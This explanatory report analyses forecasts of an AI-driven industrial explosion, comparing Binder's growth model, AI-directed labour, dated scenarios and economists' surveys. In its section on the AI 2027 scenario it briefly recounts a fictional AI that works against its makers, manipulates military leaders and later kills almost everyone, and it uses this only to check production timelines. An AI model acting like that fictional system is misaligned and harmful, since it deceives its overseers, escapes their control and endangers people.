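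Governments could also slow investment or speed it up. The United States has sped it up by letting companies immediately deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment from their taxable income. The White House estimates that the 2025 law containing this rule will raise investment by 7% to 10%. Even a 10% increase in seed investment would bring the first doubling forward by less than two months.

A ban on automated factories would matter much more, but only if it covered most countries. Binder argues that a ban in one American state would send the factories to another, and that a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than one that didn't. In the seed model, if only an economy a tenth the size of America's allowed automated industry, and it invested 13% of its GDP, it would take about eight years to build an automated sector as large as today's American economy. That is less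 than four years longer than the United States would have needed.

That calculation assumes the smaller country could buy the same chips and machine tools. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and their governments could block exports. The country would then have to develop its own, which could take far longer than four years. Export controls could therefore delay an industrial explosion more than a shortage of money would.

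## The first years of growth in today's economy

A fully automated economy would take time to start doubling every year, because today's industry makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder modelled how the American economy could move from its present mix of industries to the mix that would grow fastest. He expects electricity output to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

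### Why growth would start slowly

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery's share of output would be about 16 times as large in an economy growing at full speed as it is in the United States now, and the share of basic metals would be 11 times as large. Clothing shops and hospitals can't switch to making lathes, so the machine and metal industries would have to grow from their present small size.

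An invented example shows how much this delays everything else. Suppose an economy's machines are worth 50 times what its machine makers produce in a year. At constant output, and ignoring wear, doubling the number of machines would take 50 years. If the machine makers first used their output to expand their own factories, doubling production every six months, the economy would have twice as many machines in just over three years. But after two years they would have made only about a fifth of the machines needed.

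Machine makers could grow faster than the rest of the economy for a while because they are small and need far less electricity and transport than other industries already produce. Once machine making became a large industry, its growth would depend on how fast its suppliers could grow.

### Binder's model of the transition

Binder divides the economy into 71 sectors, because finding the best path for all 398 industries in his earlier calculation would have taken too long. Each sector starts with the buildings and equipment it has now. At every moment, an imaginary planner chooses how much each sector produces, up to its capacity, and how much new capital it gets.

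The planner can't use more of any good than the economy makes. For every good,

**output − materials used up − replacements − consumption ≥ new capital**

Consumption stays at today's level, so living standards don't fall. Net exports also stay the same, so the United States can't speed up its growth by importing more machine tools. The planner can leave a shopping centre empty but, in the basic version, can't turn it back into steel and concrete.

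Binder's planner tries to end the period with as much capital as possible in the fastest-growing mix. Other goals would give nearly the same path, according to the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described in 1958. A driver going a long way will usually take the motorway, even if it means a detour at each end. Similarly, a planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years' time should first build up machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoe factories only near the end.

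Binder runs the model with free labour and with priced labour, which includes the cost of robots and computing. The table shows how many years electricity and other utilities take to reach two, four and eight times their starting output. These results leave out construction lags.

| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
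| Priced labour, plants run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Priced labour, emergency utilization | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

With priced labour and current working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. Machinery and basic metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which are already large and use a lot of capital, are the slowest of the four sectors Binder plots.

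The cost of robots adds only about two months to the first doubling, while running plants around the clock cuts nearly two years from it. In the fast case, existing plants run at emergency capacity from the start, when there are almost no robots, so people would have to work the night shift at first. Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom, but 2.4 years is still best treated as a lower limit for the first doubling.

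### Construction delays and consumption

Construction delays add the most time at the beginning, when the economy has few machines and much of what it is building is unfinished. The next table adds a lag for all new capital and a cap on the share of GDP invested. The figures are years until utilities reach the stated multiple, with priced labour and emergency utilization.

| Maximum savings rate | Twice: no lag | Twice: half-year lag | Twice: one-year lag | Four times: no lag | Four times: half-year lag | Four times: one-year lag |
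|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 8.5 | More than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling, assuming emergency utilization of plants. If plants kept their present hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even without lags, and a half-year lag would probably extend it to about six years.

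Saving more than 70% of output doesn't help, because the machine and construction industries can't grow any faster. Saving much less delays growth, particularly the second doubling. American private investment now takes about 18% of GDP. With a savings rate of 20% and no lags, the first doubling would take almost six years.

Binder also modeled consumption growing at a fixed rate. Several sectors already use their whole surplus to supply consumers, so he gave the economy a year to build capacity before consumption began to grow. Even when consumption then grew fast, utilities doubled in about 3.2 years, compared with 2.4 years when consumption stayed flat.

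The flat-consumption case would be hard to sustain politically. Investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, while living standards don't improve. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption flat for so long.

Those savings rates also allow an estimate of total output. Americans now consume about 80% of what they produce. If the same amount of consumption took up only 40% of output, output would have doubled. At today's prices, the whole economy therefore doubles in about two years in this case, a few months before electricity does. By the fourth year it would be roughly five to eight times its original size, compared with four to five times for electricity. Machinery and construction account for the difference, so electricity is a cautious measure of growth in the early years.

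### Growth from year to year

A simple curve fits Binder's doubling times closely and can turn them into yearly growth rates. If *E* is electricity output compared with its starting level, then after *t* years

*E* = 1 + *c*(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Here *g* is the long-run growth rate, and *c* is the share of electricity supply that in effect already grows at that rate, while the rest stays flat. With present working hours, *g* is 0.53 and *c* is about 0.12. At emergency utilization, *g* is 0.71 and *c* is about 0.22.

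The last column of the table uses a half-year lag and a savings rate of 50%. It is rougher than the others because Binder gives only two doublings for that case, and its figures for years 7 and 8 are extrapolations.

| Year | Plants run as now, no lag | Emergency utilization, no lag | Emergency utilization, half-year lag, 50% savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 23% | 10% |
| 2 | 13% | 38% | 14% |
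| 3 | 19% | 56% | 19% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 24% |
| 5 | 37% | 86% | 30% |
| 6 | 45% | 94% | 36% |
| 7 | 53% | 99% | 35–40% |
| 8 | 59% | 101% | 35–40% |

In the last column, electricity output rises by about a quarter in the first two years. That would be extraordinary growth for a rich country, but it is far slower than doubling every year. Growth doesn't reach 30% a year until the fifth year. After two years, someone watching national electricity figures could reasonably conclude that forecasts of an industrial explosion had been wrong, even though the machine and metal industries were already several times larger.

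### Robots and old capital

The number of robots would grow much faster than electricity. In Binder's model, with robots costing $30,000 each and running at emergency utilization, it grows from almost nothing to about 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. In the long run it doubles about once a year.

Twenty million robots would cost about $600 billion and, working around the clock, could do the work of about 80 million people. American buildings and equipment, including homes, are worth roughly $50 trillion. The supply of robots therefore limits growth less than the supply of electricity and metals does.

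Binder checks this path against Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surges. At those rates, making 20 million robots would take between 16 months and four years. Binder considers the two paths broadly comparable, allowing for a delay while the first robot factories start up. The comparison is of little use for later years, because Denain and Rivière don't model an expansion of the whole economy.

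Binder tested whether converting old factories and shops would speed things up. The planner could demolish existing capital and recover part of its value as steel, machinery or usable buildings, but this saved a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high recovery rate. Much of the country's capital is housing, which can't be used to make machines, and most of the rest supplies goods and services that people still want. Postponing purchases of cars, refrigerators and other durable goods also made almost no difference, because these goods account for less than 2% of consumption.

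Davidson and Hadshar expect existing capital to be more useful. They argue in their Forethought note that firms could move it into robot production and so delay the need for new factories. Both views can be right because the robot industry is small. Converting a few dozen car plants could greatly increase robot production, but it wouldn't help double the number of power stations.

### People working under AI direction

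Davidson and Hadshar also think that physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years, before robots take over the manual work. People would still do that work, but AI would tell them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. AI could also redesign production processes and coordinate large projects.

Their estimate multiplies a doubling of workers' productivity, a tripling from better-run firms and a doubling of the manual workforce. The product is 12, which they round to 10.

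They base the first factor partly on studies of how much output differs between workers in the same job. In two of them, a worker three standard deviations above the average, ahead of more than 99.8% of colleagues, produced 1.6 and 1.9 times as much as the average worker. An AI would have to bring nearly everyone up to that level. Good instructions might prevent mistakes and wasted time, but people learn manual skills through practice, as one reader of the Forethought note objected. Replying to another reader, Davidson accepted that it was unclear whether AI instruction alone could raise workers to that level.

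The gain could be larger if a few workers were many times better than everyone else. David Manheim criticised Davidson and Hadshar for assuming that workers' output is normally distributed, which makes such workers extremely rare. Todd replied that studies usually find this distribution, and Manheim granted that many kinds of measured work don't allow extreme performance. A normal distribution seems reasonable for factory work, where the speed of the machines often limits even the best worker.

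The threefold gain for firms is harder to defend. It comes from studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Some of that advantage comes from better workers, who are already counted in the first factor, and some from better equipment, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations rather than three partly because of the equipment differences. Binder allows much less for AI management, about 17% more output from the same inputs.

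Whether the manual workforce could double depends on the country. The United States has many office workers who could move into manual work, though some might prefer unemployment benefits to construction jobs. Another reader pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving every office worker still wouldn't double the total. Poor countries could use tractors to free subsistence farmers for factory work. They might also gain more from AI advice, because their firms are further behind the best ones. Davidson agreed that the estimate fits the United States better and might be too low elsewhere.

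A shortage of equipment also limits all three factors. Metal and chemical plants already tend to run day and night, so extra workers would add little. Binder's growth rates with free labour imply that existing American plants could produce roughly 35% more at emergency utilization, and about twice today's output if they never stopped. Combining the emergency figure with his 17% for better management gives about 1.6 times today's output. If plants never stopped and the average one matched today's 90th percentile, output would be about three times today's. These figures are rough, but they make a two- or threefold gain from existing plants much more credible than a tenfold one.

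New factories could add the rest, but they would take time to build. Even in Binder's fastest case, with unlimited robot labour and no construction lags, electricity output takes just over five years to rise tenfold. People under AI direction could match that pace only if they got much more out of each machine than today's best plants do. One reader suggested that a tenfold rise could also come from factories switching from cars and appliances to robots. That could multiply the value of their output, but it wouldn't multiply the steel or electricity available to them.

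### Whether this phase would come before robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them, because directing workers requires only better AI, while robots also require better hardware. But they describe the change as gradual, with people keeping the tasks that robots do worst. The two phases would therefore overlap, and people could keep industry growing by doing the work that robots could not yet do.

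In Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder broke down the jobs in a machine-building economy into tasks and found that more than half of the work either disappears with the human workforce or could be done remotely. Another 6% is operating vehicles and machines, 8% is reading instruments or inspecting things, and the remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. Half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoor work such as construction, and 18% is maintenance and repair, which is the hardest to automate.

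These shares suggest how much industry a fixed number of people could staff as automation advanced.

| Work left for people | Share of all work | Industry that the same workforce could staff |
|---|---|---|
| All manual work | 33% | 3 times as much |
| Outdoor work, maintenance and repair | 17% | 6 times as much |
| Maintenance and repair only | 6% | 17 times as much |

Electricity output in Binder's model takes roughly five to eight years to rise eightfold, even without lags. People could therefore do much of the repair and outdoor work during the first two or three doublings if robots took over the factory work early on, so the first doubling doesn't require robots that can do everything. The multiples in the table are upper limits, because many of these people would have to retrain as mechanics, electricians and builders, and they might not live near the new plants.

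### The day-one assumption

Binder's model starts with robots and AI that can do every job. He says in a comment on his earlier growth calculation, posted as djbinder, that he assumes the research needed to create them is already finished. His four to five years therefore start when such robots become available, which could be well after AGI. Counting from AGI would leave out the capability lag, the time between AGI and those robots.

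Other simplifications also affect the date of the first doubling, and they don't all push it the same way.

| Simplification | Effect on the estimated date |
|---|---|
| Full automation is available on day one | Too early if counted from AGI |
| Investors redirect capital at once | Too early |
| The planner foresees every need and makes no mistakes | Too early |
| Broad sectors hide shortages of particular parts, such as gearboxes | Too early |
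| Builders need no time to learn automated construction | Too early |
| Industry starts with its present mix | Too late if investment shifts towards machinery before AGI |
| The United States can't import more machinery | Too late for one country, but not for the world |
| Production methods never improve | Too late |

Binder expects slow investors and inexperienced builders to add time and a shift towards automation before AGI to save time, but he doesn't estimate the combined effect. The shift could save a lot of time, since a shortage of machine-making capacity is the main reason the first doubling is slow. If machinery output had already doubled twice by the time capable robots arrived, much of the slow start would be over. American figures don't yet show such a shift. Chinese equipment makers are growing by about 10% a year, but at that rate two doublings would take more than 14 years.

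## Dated scenarios of a robot economy

Some forecasters write year-by-year scenarios, so they have to date steps that a formula can leave open, such as when factories begin to make robots in bulk. Readers can check those dates against events. But each scenario follows only one path, and the forecasters may think that path only slightly more likely than many others.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027. A year later, AI-run factories are making a million robots a month. *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026), by several of the same authors, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, but American output still grows by more than 80% a year from 2033. *Android Dreams* (2025), whose author draws on experience at Tesla's Optimus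 project and the robotics company Dyna, predicts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of world GDP by 2045.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2040* | *Android Dreams* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Purpose | Prediction | Recommended policy with predicted effects | Prediction |
| AI milestone | Superhuman coder in March 2027; superintelligence in December 2027 | AI matches top experts around 2035; superintelligence in 2040 | — |
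| Mass production of robots | 2028 | By 2032 | — |
| Number of robots | A million a month by the end of 2028 | US limit of 80 million in 2032 | — |
| Growth | Robot economy doubles in a year or less | US output grows by just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039 | Robots make up half of world GDP by 2045 |
| Implied lag | 12 months from superintelligence to a million robots a month | Fast growth starts about two years before AI matches top experts | About 20 years from publication to half of GDP |

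### A million robots a month in *AI 2027*

The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives decides whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. The committee keeps using it in the race ending, while in the slowdown ending the committee chooses caution and people stay in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by returning to the same decision and asking what would most likely keep people in control. The race ending is therefore the better guide to what they expected, including in industry.

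By mid-2028 in the race ending, the company's newest AI, Agent-5, far surpasses human experts in every field. It convinces American military leaders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Investors provide trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay. Agent-5 guides them through every detail of building the factories, using smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

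This arrangement removes most of the capability lag, because people do the manual work until there are enough robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe this kind of AI-directed labour. The arms race creates a demand shock, and most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity. Production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028, 21 months after AI can do the work of the best programmers.

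*AI 2027* estimates that the zones' robot economy would double in about a year if it had to make everything itself, and faster with trade. While it is small, it can buy steel, electricity and machine tools from the much larger human economy instead of first building the plants to make them. This advantage fades as the robot economy grows, because once it is as large as the human economy it has to find its own materials and energy. In the scenario, the AI planners prepare for this by building mining robots and solar panels in advance.

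The one-year figure rests mainly on a comparison with car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car plant depends on steelworks and parts suppliers with their own equipment. The one-product formula for the von Neumann growth rate roughly corrects for this. Suppose a group of plants produces its own value in goods each year, uses 45% of that output as materials and loses 8% of its capital to wear. Its growth rate is then 0.47 a year, so it doubles every 18 months. Superintelligent management would have to shorten that to a year. The text also refers readers to Forethought's work and broadly agrees with it, so its yearly doubling is not an independent estimate.

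Kokotajlo and colleagues think growth could eventually become much faster. They imagine a robot economy that resembles algae, doubling twice a day until it covers the oceans in two months. Some plants and insects multiply in weeks, and bacteria in hours, so very fast copying is physically possible. But living things build themselves with molecular machinery that engineers can't yet match, so they are better evidence about advanced nanotechnology than about robot factories.

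The story's ending depends on that faster growth, because the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. If production started at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, factories would have added only about 22 million robots by then. In the text, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32-fold, over a few years. For an economy that used to double every 20 years, this means a doubling time of just under eight months. At that rate, factories would still have added only about 28 million robots by early 2030, less than a third of the number of cars the world makes in a year.

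In the scenario, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 and continues without people. It has therefore passed Cotra's test of self-sufficiency within about two and a half years of becoming superintelligent. That is close to the shortest gap Cotra's forecasts imply, and decades sooner than Lee expects.

### What the authors have said about their dates since

*AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 saying that its authors don't know exactly when AGI will arrive. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster's median can be later than the most likely year if they give some probability to much later dates.

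The original text also allowed that AI progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. At a fifth of the speed, superintelligence would arrive 45 months after a superhuman coder instead of nine, at the end of 2030. According to AI Futures Project's announcement, superintelligence in *AI 2040* would also have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. By November 2026, Kokotajlo again expected superintelligence in 2027.

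If the build-out still took 12 months, production would now reach a million robots a month in 2031 using the date in *AI 2040*, or in 2028 using Kokotajlo's latest date. Kokotajlo has also suggested that production could reach about a billion robots a year within roughly a year of superintelligence, compared with 12 million a year in *AI 2027* over the same period.

### Fast growth with delayed superintelligence in *AI 2040*

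*AI 2040* mainly recommends a plan for governments, called Plan A. It doesn't expect governments to carry out the plan, but it does present the plan's effects as predictions. Its growth rates are therefore forecasts of what would happen if governments limited AI and robots as Plan A proposes.

In 2029, the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect, and they set a shared limit on how fast companies can train better AI. Around 2035, they nearly halt AI progress at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then spend several years making AI safe before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

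A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, reports that growth in American output rises to a bit over 80% a year in 2033 and stays there through 2039. At 80%, output doubles every 14 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes growth as roughly doubling every year. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, mentions double-digit and even triple-digit growth.

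In *AI 2040*, world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted by a reader of the announcement. That is compatible with the American growth rate. Seven years of 80% growth would multiply output by 61, so output would have to rise a little more than threefold in the first three years of the decade.

The growth comes from AI and robots working in monitored special economic zones. AI systems become able to take over most white-collar jobs, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. Participating countries limit growth in total production of robots and computing power to a factor of four each year. In 2032, the United States is limited to 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 AI chips. Robots are in such demand that a permit for one costs about $200,000.

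Binder's assumptions help explain that price. If each robot did the work of four employees, 80 million robots could do the work of 320 million people, nearly twice the present American workforce. An H100 does very roughly as many calculations per second as Binder assumes a human brain does, so there would be enough computing power for about 60 artificial minds per robot. Robots would be much scarcer than the AI to control them. At Binder's figure of $5,040 of work a week, a $30,000 robot with a $200,000 permit would pay for itself in about 46 weeks, if the company had to buy the permit only once. The reviewer would expect permits to cost even more.

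The limit on robots can't easily explain why growth stays near 80% until 2039. If the number of robots quadrupled every year, it would rise about 16,000-fold in seven years, while output rose only 61-fold. Each doubling of robots would add only about a third to output. Shortages of energy, materials or buildings would probably limit growth more than the permits well before 2039.

The 80% yearly increase in *AI 2040* is a continuous rate of 0.59. Binder gets the same rate for an American economy that reinvests everything and runs its plants at emergency utilization, after allowing for poorer resources and construction lags. The supposedly restrained economy in *AI 2040* would therefore grow about as fast as Binder's, though the match may be a coincidence, since Binder's figure is for physical output and the *AI 2040* figure is a general measure of economic output.

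In *AI 2040*, fast growth also starts about two years before AI matches the best human experts. The usual calculation, which adds two lags to the date of an AI milestone, would need a negative lag to fit this scenario. Holding AI back gives robot makers, mines and power companies time to catch up. *AI 2040* evidently assumes that AI well below superintelligence could support a doubling of output every 14 months, so it is a more direct forecast of what human-level AI could do than *AI 2027* is.

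One purpose of limiting growth is to prevent another arms race. Alexander gives the example of American and Chinese economies that start at the same size and grow by 150% and 100% a year, respectively. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that the plan is hostile to growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor.

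Some of the story's most striking figures are a poor guide to the speed of physical growth. According to Alexander, a yearly payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. The payment grows 64-fold in two years, while 80% annual growth would raise output only 3.2-fold over the same period. It rises so quickly because the government ties it to the production of computing power, which grows much faster than the production of most other goods.

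The reviewer expects growth of 30% to 60% a year, a doubling every 1.5 to 2.6 years. Since the reviewer also expects weaker restrictions than those in Plan A, the lower forecast must reflect doubts about how fast the economy could grow, not only about policy. But the reviewer expects robots to spread sooner than in the story, with a large shock to employment around 2031 if governments don't intervene, so a limit in 2032 would come slightly too late.

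The robot limit might also be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while a limit based on current numbers would preserve it. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two, which could make growth in the early 2030s faster than in the story.

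### What half of world GDP would mean in *Android Dreams*

*Android Dreams* treats robotics as the hardest area of AI but presents several new approaches as clear paths to "embodied general intelligence", a general ability to act in the physical world. It predicts robots' share of the economy in 2045, a share that very different growth rates could produce.

If robots only replaced people in existing work, they could reach half of world GDP without growth speeding up. If instead everything robots produced was additional output and the rest of the economy grew by 3% a year, total output would be about 3.6 times as large after 20 years, an average growth rate of 6.6% a year.

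That average could hide very fast growth near the end. If robots produced 0.01% of world output in 2025 (an invented figure), their output would have to double every 17 months to equal the rest of world output by 2045. Total output would then grow by about 33% over the following year. *Android Dreams* is therefore compatible with an industrial explosion that becomes obvious only in the 2040s, but its headline prediction doesn't require one.

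### Objections to the robot passages

One reader of *AI 2027* thought the story relied too much on humanoids. The reader argued that billions of people already have that shape and can follow instructions, and that a superintelligence could design better bodies for a fully automated economy. They suggested small machines with long arms, or four-legged ones with wheels for feet.

Kokotajlo agreed that he should have emphasised humanoids less. He had meant the robots to include machine tools, autonomous vehicles and other designs. He still thinks humanoids would be useful, because they can switch between many tasks and don't need people to move or maintain them. If manufacturers could mass-produce only a few designs at first, he would choose humanoids for their flexibility and add specialised machines later.

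Another reader proposed a test for self-copying industry that works for robots of any shape. If 500 humanoids can make more than 500 new ones, along with the factory and machines they need, before their own bodies wear out, then the robots and their equipment can sustain and expand themselves. A group of 200 crab-like robots for heavy work and 200 octopus-like ones for delicate work might do the same job more cheaply.

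This objection makes the story's production figures more plausible. Quadrupeds, for example, need fewer of the small precision gearboxes that limit humanoid production. A planner who wanted to expand industry quickly would have good reason to build machines that avoid the scarcest parts.

Factory integration is a more serious problem for the forecast dates. In a 2026 discussion of the project's forecasts, a reader asked what would happen if capable robots arrived long after AI had automated office work, or if investment collapsed first. The reply was that the two kinds of automation are correlated, so AI companies that are close to automating AI research are probably also close to having robots that can build and operate power plants, mines and chip factories. According to the reply, shortages of power and chips would slow growth, but not by enough to rule out the forecast rates.

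Someone with long experience of industrial sites disagreed, arguing that even work that looks basic, such as folding sheet metal, is extremely difficult for machine learning, and that many such tasks need specialists. They said factories that build other factories would take years to get running even on very aggressive assumptions, partly because of permits, raw materials and transport.

The special economic zones in *AI 2027* deal with permits by waiving regulations. They don't remove the need for specialist knowledge, but human workers could still provide it in 2028. The critic's examples from business history are less convincing, because a company can expand production enormously before it goes public or makes a profit. The examples are SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 and was only just reaching the stock market in 2026, and Uber, which took 14 years to become profitable.

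The reply also depends on what AI companies must do before their systems can operate factories. A superintelligence might learn to fold sheet metal quickly, but it would need machines, materials and time to practise. The 12 months in *AI 2027* have to cover this learning as well as designing the robots and converting the factories.

### How the scenarios compare with measured production

Humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 5,300 a month. If production kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 27,000 a month by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* would then require production to grow 37-fold in one year, to about 1 million a month.

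The million robots a month don't all have to be humanoids. Including industrial arms and quadrupeds, but not vacuum cleaners, brings the current total to about 62,000 a month, using 2025 figures for those two types. Production would then need to rise 16-fold to reach a million.

| Production | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 2024 to 2025 | 1.11 | Nearly 7 years |
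| Humanoids, 2025 to 2026 | 3.4 | 7 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Limit on robots in *AI 2040* | 4 | 6 months |
| *AI 2027*, counting arms and quadrupeds | 16 | 3 months |
| *AI 2027*, counting only humanoids | 37 | 2.3 months |

Both figures for *AI 2027* are far above even the fastest wartime expansion in Denain and Rivière's comparison. A million robots a month is also 12 times the planned output of Tesla's Fremont line. *AI 2027* expects superintelligence to outperform wartime managers, but this part of the scenario requires it to do so by a wide margin in its first year. Even if superintelligence arrives in 2027, the end of 2028 looks too early for a million robots a month.

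The rise in *AI 2040* is much closer to current growth. If humanoid production kept growing 3.4-fold each year, manufacturers would have built about 118 million humanoids by the end of 2032. The American limit of 80 million would be about two-thirds of that total, or less if the limit also covered other kinds of robots. Sustaining such growth for six more years would be hard. If production doubled every nine months instead, manufacturers would have built only about 23 million humanoids by then.

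The price of robot work would also have to fall much faster than it has so far. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that present-day robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. These tasks account for 34% of working hours. But robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Robots' abilities have improved slowly too. Each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, halving the remainder would take 34 years.

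These trends come from a period without human-level AI, so they can't rule out a sudden change. But the demand for robots in *AI 2040* requires one within about six years. Companies that can now save money by using robots for only 0.3% of tasks would have to be willing to pay $200,000 for permission to use one more robot.

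## What economists and survey panels expect

Economists mostly expect far slower growth than the scenario writers do. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in March 2026, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, even if robots could do the full range of work in advanced factories by the end of 2030. That is slower than the economy's average growth between 1951 and 1973, and about a thirtieth of the 100% growth rate at which output would double every year. Much of the gap comes from economists' belief that some tasks will still need people and that those tasks will limit total output.

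### The March 2026 survey

The institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 with researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. It analysed answers from five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Most of the published results combine the two AI groups as "AI experts".

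Respondents judged which of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030. Each covers robots as well as software.

| Scenario | Robots at home | Robots in advanced factories | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Repeat specific tasks that need precision but little adaptability | 38.6% |
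| Moderate | Do those chores in any American home as fast as most people | Switch between tasks without extensive reprogramming | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing, faster than most people | Do the full range of tasks, including those needing the most dexterity | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A task counts only if the computing costs no more than a professional's pay, but the definition sets no limit on the price of the robot's body. The rapid scenario could therefore begin with very few robots at work.

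The next table gives median forecasts of yearly growth in real GDP. The last column shows the range that a typical respondent considered 80% likely.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, rapid | Range for 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
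| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The forecasts for 2025–2029 provide little information about robot-driven growth because they end at the start of 2030, almost a year before the date the scenarios describe.

The late 2040s are a much better test. In the rapid scenario, capable robots would have existed for at least 14 years by then. That is well beyond the four to five years Binder gives for the first doubling, and it covers most of the 10 to 20 years Lee gives for building a large robot workforce. Robot-driven growth would have had time to begin, so the 3.5% forecast reflects a real disagreement with Binder, not just an earlier date.

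Opinions vary a good deal within each group. The economists' pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario give a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 8.4% a year, which would double the economy in under nine years. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%, but the pooled results count anything over 10% as 10%, so they don't show how extreme those forecasts were. The researchers also flagged any median forecast above 30% as a possible typing error, although respondents could keep it. Both limits are far below the 100% annual growth needed for the economy to double every year.

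The economists' median of 3.5% is also adjusted for who took part. Participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited, and correcting for this lowered the median from 4.0%.

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. In its summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that some economists also cited the years it takes to build power plants and robot factories, and others noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. If capable robots exist by 2030, construction delays can't explain slow growth in the late 2040s, because Binder's figure of four to five years already includes those delays. Slow adoption is a stronger reason, but the earlier machines still needed people to run them. The researchers suspect that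 some respondents also stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

### The weak-links model

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the most developed argument for a slow acceleration. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. A task that improves slowly is a "weak link", because doing more of the other tasks can't make up for it.

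For a list of separate tasks, their production function is

***Y* = *Z* [Σ *αᵢYᵢ*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))**

where *Y* is total output, *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i*, *αᵢ* is its importance and *Z* is general productivity. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Machines and people can each do any task, so

***Yᵢ* = *mᵢKᵢ* + *pᵢLᵢ***

where *Kᵢ* and *Lᵢ* are the machines and people assigned to the task, and *mᵢ* and *pᵢ* are how productive they are at it. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply.

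When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, manufacturing and care, and starts with 100 units of each. If *σ* is 0.5 and robots raise manufacturing to 1,000 while care stays at 100, total output is 1 / (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/100), or about 182. The table gives other cases.

| Manufacturing | Total output if *σ* = 0.3 | If *σ* = 0.5 | If *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
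| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 125 | 133 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 134 | 182 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 135 | 200 | Unlimited |

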